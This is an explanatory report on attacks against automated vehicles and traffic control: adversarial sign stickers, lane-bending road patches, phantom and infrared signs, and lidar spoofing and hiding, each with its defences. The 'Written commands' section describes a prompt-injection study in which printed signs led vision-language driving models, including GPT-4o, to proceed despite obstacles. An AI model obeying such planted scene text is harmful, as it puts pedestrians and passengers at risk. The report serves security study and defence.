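# Security and failure of automated vehicles and traffic control, with the 2018 Uber crash as a safety case

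## How automated vehicles and traffic signals work, and what can go wrong

An automated vehicle uses sensors and software to do some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. A traffic signal is a simpler system that works in a similar way. Detectors in or above the road send data to a roadside computer, which sets the lights. Both systems act on measurements of the street and can check them only against other measurements, so a false reading, a software fault or a forged message can create a physical hazard.

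SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 a person drives, perhaps with warnings or automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. Level 1 adds continuous help with either steering or speed, and level 2 adds both, but at both levels the person must still watch the road the whole time. From level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that make up an automated driving system do the whole driving task while engaged. A level 3 system may prompt a person to take over. A level 4 system must work without that help, if necessary by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop. A level 5 system would work wherever a competent human could drive, but no vehicle has one.

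The automation levels describe what a vehicle's makers intend it to do, not how well it drives. Test vehicles are awkward to classify because their software is meant to drive alone, but a safety driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The Uber vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was one of these test vehicles.

Every system below level 5 also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. For a robotaxi (a taxi that an automated driving system drives, usually with nobody at the wheel), much of this domain can be drawn on a map. Motional's service in Las Vegas covers the Strip and nearby shopping districts but no highways, according to BOL News' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches its first driverless Uber robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. Regulators can further restrict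 where robotaxis drive. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from every freeway in the state, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo is still the largest operator in the United States in late 2026, with 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Tesla carries passengers with no supervisor in the car in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, also lists San Antonio and notes that drivers still supervise Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. Motional began driverless rides on 2 December with about 24 vehicles. Pony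 AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), with driverless vehicles working in the Chinese cities of Shenzhen and Shanghai and an invitation-only driverless trial in Zagreb. Baidu's Apollo Go has a "footprint" of 30 cities, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, but that figure seems to include test sites. Apollo Go sells driverless rides in Dubai but is only testing on open roads in London.

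### One pedestrian, six stages

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 45 metres ahead. She is 4 metres to the side of the car's path and walks at 1.4 metres a second, so both will reach the same spot in about three seconds. If the brakes take half a second to engage and then slow the car by 6 metres per second each second, the car needs about 26 metres to stop. That leaves about 1.25 seconds to decide whether to brake.

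The vehicle's sensors first collect raw, unlabelled data. Each camera produces a grid of brightness and colour values, the lidar produces a cloud of points, and the radar produces a set of radio echoes. In the next stage, perception, a trained network turns this data into a list of objects, each with a box around it, a class such as pedestrian or car, and a confidence score.

Each such list describes a single moment. Tracking links an object's box in one frame to its box in the previous frame, building a position history that the software uses to estimate speed. If a link fails, the software treats the object as new and, without a history, has little basis for estimating its speed. Prediction uses the track to estimate where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The object's class matters here because people on foot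 and people on bicycles move differently. Planning then chooses the vehicle's path and speed to keep it clear of the predicted paths. Control converts the plan into steering angle, power and brake pressure.

Other accounts divide the pipeline differently. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, count three modules, with tracking inside perception and prediction inside planning. More importantly, they point out that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. If perception labels the pedestrian as a bush, prediction will keep her at the kerb, planning will maintain speed and control will carry out the plan, all without a fault in the other five stages. A later stage may also filter out an error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a separate review of 121 papers, stress that a successful attack on one component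 does not guarantee harm on the road.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. It is the only sensor on the car that can distinguish a red light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from apparent size, perspective or a second lens. Khan and colleagues add that cameras are cheap and capture a lot of detail but work badly in low light.

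Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so the echo from a pedestrian 45 metres away returns after 300 billionths of a second, and a timing error of ten billionths would change her measured distance by 1.5 metres. Lidar measures depth precisely but records few points on a distant object. At 45 metres, beams 0.2 degrees apart land 16 centimetres apart, which puts about three columns of points on a person half a metre wide. Fog and spray also scatter the pulses.

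Radar works far better in fog and rain. It sends out radio waves that sweep through a band of frequencies and mixes the echo with the outgoing signal. The frequency difference between the two gives distance, and the Doppler shift gives speed. But radar measures direction imprecisely, and it measures only speed towards or away from the sensor. A pedestrian crossing in front of the car approaches it at almost the same rate as the parked cars beside her, so the speed reading barely distinguishes her from them.

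The other two sensors locate the vehicle itself. A receiver for GPS or another satellite system compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites and solves for three coordinates and its own clock error. The signals are very faint at ground level, buildings block or reflect them, and an ordinary position fix can be off by a few metres, about the width of a lane. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation and needs no outside signal, but its position estimate drifts as errors build up. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position out by half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

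Inertial readings give a smooth position estimate that drifts over time, so the software corrects it with satellite fixes, which are noisier but do not drift. It commonly combines the two with a Kalman filter, which weights each source by its expected error. Matching camera or lidar data against a detailed map makes the estimate more accurate, often to within centimetres.

### Combining the sensors

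Sensor fusion, the combining of data from several kinds of sensor into one picture, comes in two main forms. Early fusion merges the data before the software detects any objects. For example, the software might project each lidar point onto the camera image so that a neural network can process colour and depth together. This lets weak evidence from two sensors add up, but it takes a lot of computing and requires knowing exactly how the sensors are positioned relative to each other.

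Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then compares the results. A common test divides the area that two detectors' boxes share by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1. Shifting one box sideways by half its width lowers the score to a third, which fails if the threshold is a half. For the pedestrian at 45 metres, half a width is 25 centimetres, and a sensor that has turned a third of a degree on its mount will shift the box that far.

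Lidar sometimes detects an object that the camera doesn't. If the system brakes whenever either sensor detects something, it will brake more often for objects that aren't there, but if it waits for both to agree, it will miss more people. No setting avoids both errors, so designers have to choose between them. Khan and colleagues conclude that the logic that reconciles the sensors can itself be attacked, and they found that few of the studies they reviewed had examined it.

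### End-to-end and vision-language models

The six stages are a design choice. In an end-to-end design, one network turns sensor data into a path or direct control commands, and it learns which information to pass along internally. It can therefore use hints, such as the turn of a pedestrian's head, that could be lost if the pedestrian were reduced to a box and a label. After a failure, however, investigators may find no object list or track to show where things went wrong. Many such networks do produce object lists as a by-product, which helps, but the driving output may not depend on them. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, can also apply general knowledge to an unusual scene, such as one with a handwritten detour sign. However, they are slow for a task with a second and a quarter to spare, and their description of a scene can be fluent but wrong.

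Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Motional paused its rollout to redesign its technology around large AI models. Waymo's approach is somewhere in between. In late 2025 it described a large model that it trains as a whole and that includes a vision-language component, but the model's parts still pass explicit representations of objects and road features to one another. Pony AI reports refining its driving model in simulation by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), but that description doesn't specify how the model is divided internally.

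Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end and foundation-model designs from their review because they consider these architectures unusual. Much of the published research on attacks therefore concerns modular designs, which part of the industry is moving away from, and results for one kind of design may not apply to the other.

### The signals at a junction

If the pedestrian crosses at a junction with lights, her safety also depends on the traffic signal system. Sensors detect waiting or approaching vehicles. The classic type is a loop of wire under the asphalt that carries an alternating current. A car's metal body changes the loop's inductance, and the electronics pick up the change. Cameras and radar on poles also detect vehicles, and pedestrians have a push button. The sensors and buttons send signals to the signal controller, the roadside computer that sets the lights, which is usually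 in a metal cabinet near the kerb.

In the United States, the cabinet also holds a conflict monitor, a separate device that measures the voltage on the lamp circuits and compares it with a stored table of which greens may show together. If two conflicting greens come on for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor overrides the controller and switches the junction to flashing red. Because the monitor is separate, a bug in the controller's software does not disable it. But it does not guard against a bad timing plan, such as one that leaves a queue waiting for ten minutes.

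A central management system connects a city's controllers over cable or radio, and staff use it to load timing plans and read fault reports. There are three kinds of plan. Fixed-time control repeats the same sequence with the same durations, perhaps with a different plan for rush hour. Actuated control responds to the detectors: a green might last at least 7 seconds and gain 3 more for each arriving car, up to a maximum of 40. Adaptive control recalculates the durations from measured traffic, often for many junctions together. A false detection has no effect on fixed-time control, but it makes actuated control give green time to an empty road, and with adaptive control the error can spread to neighbouring junctions.

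### Three sources of harm

Sometimes a component breaks, as when a lidar motor seizes, a brake controller fails, or a detector loop snaps. Ordinary programming bugs are in the same category. The ISO 26262 standard deals with this kind of hazard in road vehicles.

In other cases everything works as built, but the design covers the situation badly or not at all. A separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses these failures. The incidents behind California's freeway order seem to be an example. Three Waymo vehicles drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and CBS News mentions no broken part. Such failures are hard to distinguish from bugs, because a trained network has no line of code that makes it ignore cones.

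A third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate interference. An attacker may spoof a sensor or receiver by sending it a false signal that it accepts as real. An attacker can also use an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output, or break into a computer.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Backup sensors protect well against random breakage. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand hours, independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. That calculation doesn't hold when thick fog degrades camera and lidar together, or when an attacker deliberately targets both. When one cause disables several safeguards, or many vehicles, at once, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

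The table lists the main attack surfaces, the places where an outsider can feed input into the system. It also gives the effects an attack could have in principle.

| Entry point | Access needed | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scene in front of the cameras | A place to put a sticker, sign or projector | Missed, invented or misread object or sign |
| Lidar and radar | A transmitter within range, usually in line of sight | Phantom or hidden object, wrong distance or speed |
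| Satellite positioning | A radio transmitter near the vehicle | Wrong position, drift out of lane |
| Network inside the vehicle | A physical connection, or a flaw in a wireless component | False commands or readings at brakes and steering |
| Apps, fleet servers and software updates | Stolen credentials or a flaw in an online service | Interference with many vehicles at once |
| Vehicle detectors at a junction | Presence at the roadside, or radio range if they are wireless | Green time wasted or withheld |
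| Signal controller | The cabinet, or the network behind it | Changed timings, junction forced to flashing red |
| Central traffic management | A login or a foothold in the operator's network | Disrupted timing across a city |

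## Altered signs, stickers and projections that mislead cameras

Changing the scene in front of an automated vehicle's cameras takes less access than any other way of interfering with the vehicle. Anyone who can reach a road sign can put a sticker on it. But a random sticker probably won't change how a trained model labels the sign, so attackers search mathematically for patterns that will.

### The search for an adversarial example

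An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a class, such as "stop sign". The model's weights, $\theta$, are numbers that engineers adjust during training to reduce a loss $J$, which is large when the model's answer is wrong. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The attacker uses calculus to find the direction in which each pixel should change, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, then recalculates and repeats.

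Small changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. Suppose a toy model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value lies between 0 and 1 and each weight is either 0.1 or -0.1, changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total will raise it by about 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.06. Real networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in a similar way.

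A pattern that works on one stored image often fails on the street. The distance and angle keep changing, printers get colours wrong, and a camera may not pick up very faint marks. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, addressed this by optimising a single pattern over many pictures of a sign. They searched for the pattern $\delta$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

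$$\lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

- $x_i$ is one picture of the sign from a collection $X^V$, which contains photographs at different distances, angles and light levels as well as computer-altered versions. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that collection.
- $M_x$ is a mask with ones where the stickers may go and zeros everywhere else.
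- $T_i$ turns and scales the pattern to fit the sign in picture $x_i$.
- $y^*$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45". $J$ is small when the model gives that answer.
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ measures the overall size of the pattern, and $\lambda$ sets how much size counts. A larger $\lambda$ gives a fainter pattern.
- NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

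Because performance is averaged across distances, a pattern that works fairly well at every distance scores higher than one that works perfectly from 5 metres but fails from 20.

This calculation requires the model's weights, so the attack is a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights can compute a pattern on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one. Researchers call this a black-box transfer attack.

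### The stop-sign stickers of 2017

Eykholt and colleagues tested their patterns on two classifiers they had built. The first distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign with 91% accuracy. The researchers put abstract black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet (12 metres) away. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" all 15 times. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering worked 10 times out of 15, and the photographs in which they failed were all taken from within 10 feet.

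The team then filmed the sign with a phone from a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The first classifier labelled an unaltered sign correctly in every frame. The abstract stickers made it report the wrong speed limit in 84.8% of frames, and a printed poster covering the whole sign did so in all of them. On the second classifier, which used mostly German signs, the stickers worked in 87.5% of frames.

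These classifiers were easier targets than a car's own software because the researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, so the classifier only had to label it. When they cropped less carefully, the rate for the first classifier fell to about 70%, although the classifier still gave some wrong answer about 90% of the time. A vehicle needs a detector, which must also find the sign in the full scene. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites several studies in which altered signs posed no danger to the detectors of the time, but it also describes attacks that did fool detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

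### From frames to a whole approach

The 84.8% figure is an attack success rate per frame, but a car sees a sign in many frames, so the chance of fooling it depends on how it combines them. Suppose each frame were an independent trial. If the attack had to fool the classifier in ten frames in a row, it would succeed about 19% of the time (0.848 to the tenth power). If the car instead took a majority vote over ten frames, the attack would need to fool only six and would succeed about 99% of the time.

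Neighbouring frames are also not independent. They show the same stickers in the same light from almost the same place, so successes and failures come in runs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, printed three attacks meant to hide a stop sign from a detector and tested each one outdoors on the model it was designed for. One was a later version of the 2017 stickers, and the other two came from research teams in 2019 and 2022. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

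| Distance from the sign | Later version of the 2017 stickers | 2019 attack | 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

The stickers misled the camera in every frame beyond 25 metres, but between 5 and 10 metres ten successes in a row would be almost impossible. The car gets a clear look at the sign as it comes closer, which the stickers' average success rate of 56.8% doesn't show. Applying that average to every frame, and treating the frames as independent, gives a 0.35% chance of ten successes in a row regardless of distance.

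### Tests on production cars

Wang and colleagues also tried the three attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't say which cars they used, but all four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, which made five pairings of car and sign. The team computed each attack on two substitute models, giving 30 combinations, and drove past the sign three times for each. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

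In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67% per drive past the sign, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to other models.

The researchers suspected that the cars were storing signs. To check, they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. In such a car, a hiding attack must work at every moment when the system could store the sign, but an attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once. Wang and colleagues estimate the chance of hiding a sign for the whole approach as

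$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i\right)^{d/(nvt)}$$

where $d$ is the distance at which the system can first detect the sign, $n$ is the number of stretches into which they divide that distance, and $f_i$ is the attack's success rate per frame in stretch $i$. The car's speed is $v$, and $t$ is the shortest time it needs to store a sign. The car therefore has $d/(vt)$ chances to store it. At 15 metres a second, with a detection distance of 30 metres and a storage time of 0.4 seconds, there are five chances. An attack that works half the time then has a 3% chance of hiding the sign throughout, but a 97% chance of getting the car to store a false one.

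Averaged over typical speeds and storage times, this formula lowers the table's three averages to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. It probably overcorrects somewhat, because it multiplies the success rates for each stretch as if they were independent. Lighting that helps the attack at 25 metres will often help at 15 metres too, so an unbroken run of successes is more likely than the formula predicts.

Storage is also unlikely to fully explain the failures. One of the four cars did not retain signs in the test, yet all six attacks on it failed. The only car the attacks fooled did retain signs. Poor transfer from the substitute models could explain this pattern just as well.

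The low test speed may also have helped the cars. The team drove at 5 mph for safety, so a 50-metre approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph it would take less than four seconds, giving the car far fewer chances to store the sign. The results are still the best available evidence on production cars, and they suggest that someone without access to a car's model would usually fail to hide a sign with these methods. They are weaker evidence about false signs, which the team didn't try on the cars.

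### Patches on the road

Lane centring, a level 2 function, steers a car along the middle of its lane. A neural network finds the lane lines in the camera image, and a controller steers between them. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, designed patches that look like dirty road repairs and bend the lane lines in the network's output. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used in real cars.

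Fooling the network in a single frame barely changes the car's path. The steering angle can change by only 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, so at 45 mph one bad frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch has to keep working as the car drifts and the camera's view changes. Sato and colleagues therefore modelled the car's motion while optimising the patch, updating each frame to reflect the drift caused by earlier ones. They could not differentiate through the steering controller to find each pixel's effect, so they used a new loss function that optimised the bend in the detected lane instead.

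The researchers counted the attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average time a driver needs to react. On a highway, leaving the lane meant moving 0.735 metres sideways. In 80 scenarios from recordings of real drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took 0.903 seconds or less on average, so even an attentive driver would often react too late.

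In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. In ten trials with a real car, it hit dummy obstacles every time, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. But the team fed a recorded attack into the real car's system instead of driving it over a printed patch. The trials therefore show that emergency braking may not prevent a crash when a car steers wrongly, but not how reliably a patch on real asphalt would cause the steering error. The attack also assumes full knowledge of the lane-centring system and a clear road ahead.

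### Brief images and infrared light

A fake road sign may need to appear only briefly to make a car react. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. They studied the Tesla Model X, with two generations of hardware, and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance camera. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, which summarises a Wired article, instead gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. A driver could easily miss a sign shown for either length of time. The experiments date from 2020 or earlier and don't show how current cars would react.

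*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) distinguishes projected signs from adversarial examples. A projected sign contains no hidden pattern, and a person who noticed it would also read it as a sign. The model works as trained, and the mistake is treating a flat image as a real object.

Infrared attacks shine near-infrared light on parts of a sign, which camera sensors detect but people can't see. *Invisible Reflections*, a 2024 attack by Takami Sato and others, used the reflections of an infrared laser. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reported average success rates above 90% at almost all the camera distances and lane positions tested. The rate fell at longer distances when the camera was 1.5 metres to the side, because the reflection of the light source became more prominent on the sign.

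*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) lists several weaknesses of earlier infrared attacks, including high-power lasers and fixed patterns. The researchers built a display whose infrared lights spin fast enough to blur into an image. An attacker can change the image or switch it on for a chosen moment. An infrared-blocking filter on the lens would stop most of this light, but some driver-assistance cameras are designed to detect infrared because it helps them at night.

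### Written commands

Vision-language models can read text in a scene, and that text can influence their driving decisions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding signs with short written instructions to the images given to DriveLM. This research system asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images, then chooses an action such as braking or turning left.

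Not every sign worked. With pedestrians on the crossing, DriveLM still decided to stop when the sign read "Go Onward" or "Proceed". It went ahead only after the researchers changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign. They therefore automated the search for effective words and colours, using the model's answers but not its weights, and optimised each sign over several images. In a separate drone-landing task, a sign optimised for a single image worked 84% of the time on that image but only 48% on new ones. A sign optimised over many images worked about 72% of the time on both those images and new ones.

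With GPT-4o as DriveLM's underlying model, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.9% of new driving images, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL2.5, an open model, the rate was 51.3% with a sign and 33.1% without, so the signs added only about 18 percentage points.

The team then printed the signs and tested them on a small robot car with another robot blocking its path. They measured success across photographs taken in different positions and lighting. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. In one case, its written explanation included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

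Both models were general-purpose systems from 2024 without special training for driving, so these figures can't be applied to a robotaxi. Burbano and colleagues argue that training a model for driving would not by itself remove the weakness, but they didn't test this. A production vehicle may also have a separate collision check that overrides the model.

### Defences for camera models

The most direct defence is adversarial training. For each training image, engineers search for the most damaging change from a chosen set $S$, then adjust the weights so that the model still gives the true label $y$:

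$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This helps mainly against the kinds of change in $S$. A model trained to withstand faint noise across the whole image may still misread a sign with a bold sticker. The extra search also slows training, and the model often loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

Other defences blur or randomise the image, or otherwise disrupt the calculation that an attacker uses to find a pattern. They can look strong until they are tested by an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs around it. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine recent defences for image classifiers. Seven relied on disrupting the calculation, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. They worked with digital images rather than cameras on cars. There is less evidence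 from the road, and Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the main gaps in research on attacks against perception.

Another option is to change the signs. In *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), researchers tested new designs against a strengthened version of the 2017 sticker attack, which was more effective than the other attacks they tried. They added the stickers digitally and argue that printing and placement errors would weaken a real attack, so a model's true accuracy should be at least as high as they report. That holds only for the attacks they tested, and someone might design a more effective one for the new signs. A road authority would have to replace its signs before it could find out.

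To guard against projected images, a vehicle needs to check whether an object is real. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), an early version of the billboard study, describes a model that does this by examining an object's surroundings, surface and reflected light. The model had a 0.99 probability of rating a randomly chosen phantom as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real object, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A later version of the model uses four neural networks, according to RSA Conference's *Securing Tesla and Mobileye from Split-Second Phantom Attacks*.

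Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a detector for lasers aimed at cameras, which runs on a compact computer with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the errors are false alarms. This matters a great deal in a car because, at 20 frames a second, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 12 false alarms a minute.

Burbano and colleagues only outline defences against written commands. A filter could remove text from the image before the model processes it, but then a car could not read a temporary detour notice or a road worker's sign. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction works in a closed setting such as a home, but not on a public street. The model would have to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation, which the robot car's model failed to do.

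For ordinary road signs, designers can also change how long a car must detect a sign before storing it. A longer wait makes a brief false sign less likely to register, but it also gives the car fewer chances to detect a real sign that someone is trying to hide. In the earlier example, where an attack works half the time, cutting the car's chances from five to two lowers the risk of storing a false sign from 97% to 75% but raises the risk of missing a real one from 3% to 25%.

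## False signals to lidar, radar and satellite positioning

An attacker can target lidar, radar and satellite receivers by sending false signals, because all three work out distance from the timing of a signal. This is more direct than using stickers or projected signs to change the scene in front of a camera.

A lidar calculates distance by multiplying the speed of light by half the delay between a pulse and its echo. If a false echo arrives 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) later than the real one, the lidar places the point 10 metres too far away. It takes the point's direction from where the laser was aimed when it fired, so a false pulse can change the point's distance but not its direction. To draw a shape, an attacker has to time a separate pulse for each beam that crosses it.

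### Adding objects

In 2015, researchers recorded a lidar's pulses and sent them back. The copies always arrived late, so the false objects could appear only behind the attacker's device. Later attackers used a light detector to follow the lidar's scan, predicted its next pulse and fired early enough to place points closer to the car. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of false points grew from about 10 in 2017 to 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points.

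With so few points, attackers also had to exploit weaknesses in the software that detects objects. In Adv-LiDAR, a 2019 attack, Yulong Cao and others searched for a small cluster of points that the software would classify as an obstacle, much as people attacking cameras search for sticker patterns. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that the attack made Apollo, Baidu's driving software, detect an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives the claimed success rate as 75%.

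The Adv-LiDAR attack required the detector's weights, but *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that does not. A car that is far away or mostly hidden behind another returns few points, and detectors learn to accept these sparse patterns as cars. The attack reproduces such a pattern close to the vehicle with at most 200 points.

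Both teams fired lasers at a Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-beam lidar from 2016. They measured the effect on detectors mostly by adding modelled points to recorded scenes, so neither success rate was measured on a moving car. With better optics and electronics, Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 points into a stationary VLP-16 from up to 10 metres away. Each point landed within about 10 centimetres of its intended position, although the whole shape jumped by about 35 centimetres between scans. At that quality, an attacker can fake a complete car without exploiting a weakness in the detector.

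### Hiding objects

Hiding a real object is more dangerous than adding a false one, and it takes less precision. One laser pulse can produce several echoes, for example from a window and the wall behind it, and many lidars keep only the strongest by default. Lidars and driving software also delete points very close to the sensor, where measurements are unreliable. The VLP-16 lidar deletes all points within 40 centimetres, and the Apollo driving software deletes all points within 90 centimetres.

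*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) combined these two features. A laser produced a strong false echo that seemed to come from within the deleted zone. The lidar kept the false echo instead of the weaker one from a pedestrian, and the filter then removed it, so the detector received no echo from the pedestrian. The attack cleared a 45-degree sector indoors at a distance of 2.5 metres.

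The team also tested the attack on a car that a person drove towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h. They used a roadside laser 5 metres ahead, aimed by a camera-based tracker, to try to erase the cone. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time and all of them 83.6% of the time, apparently counted per scan. At that speed the car covers 5 metres in less than four seconds, so the test is little evidence of how the attack would work on a car approaching at normal driving speed. The crashes that Cao and colleagues report all happened in a simulator, where they assumed that the laser removed every point in the target area.

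A defence against attacks that add fake objects can make it easier to hide real ones. Sun and colleagues proposed CARLO, which rejects a detected car if its lidar points don't fit the way solid objects block light. When a hiding attack leaves a few real points behind, CARLO can wrongly treat them as fake and reject the detection. Cao and colleagues found that with CARLO running, an attacker had to remove points from only 2.7 degrees of the lidar's view on average to hide a pedestrian, compared with 3.34 degrees without it.

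They then tested two defences of their own on real and synthetic attack data. The first checks for suspicious shadows, the empty regions behind solid objects in a point cloud. It caught 91.2% of attacks but raised a false alarm in 17.5% of normal cases. The second looks for gaps in the directions from which points arrive. It caught every attack, with false alarms in 0.02% of normal cases. If that rate applies to each scan, a lidar making ten scans a second would raise a false alarm about every eight minutes.

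### Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting

Many newer lidars have two features that make spoofing harder, although manufacturers added them to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when the next one will come. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds puts a false point 15 metres out of place. Pulse fingerprinting marks the lidar's pulses so that it can recognise their echoes. The Hesai XT32, for example, sends pairs of pulses and seems to accept an echo only if the gap between the two is right.

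Sato and colleagues studied nine lidars in stationary tests and measured the injection of false points on seven. They could draw a shape of their choice only on the VLP-16. Randomisation or fingerprinting prevented this on all five newer models. The older VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance.

The researchers used these measurements to simulate attacks meant to make five object detectors report a car that wasn't there. They counted any detection that overlapped the target area as a success. Without randomisation, the attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector, and randomisation lowered the averages to between 16% and 34%. But all five detectors had been trained on the same dataset. When the team trained one of them on two other datasets, it still reported a car despite randomisation, in 90% of cases with one dataset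 and 100% with the other. Those versions could classify as few as ten scattered points as a car, so the protection depends on the detector as well as the lidar.

Randomised pulse timing does much less to prevent an attacker from hiding real objects. Sato and colleagues fired pulses more frequently than the lidar did, so that a false pulse interfered with every measurement. This attack, called high-frequency removal, doesn't require predicting when the lidar will fire. If the false pulses arrive every $T$ seconds, each affected point appears at a random distance between zero and $cT/2$, and the object's shape is lost in the noise. On the Livox Horizon, which has randomised timing, the attack removed about 80% of the points across an 82-degree sector. In an outdoor test with a real lidar, Apollo's detector missed five cars for more than ten seconds.

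The same attack removed only about 2% of the points when used against the XT32's fingerprinting, because few of the false pulses had the right gap. But fingerprinting did little to stop false objects in the simulations, lowering the success rate by only 3% on average. The results differ because the roughly 100 false pulses that are accepted may be enough to suggest a car, while deleting that many points from a real car leaves most of it visible.

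A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match, but it would require more pulses for each measurement. Doubling the pulses doubles the laser's output, which may exceed what is safe for people's eyes. Weaker pulses would shorten the lidar's range.

### Tests at 60 km/h

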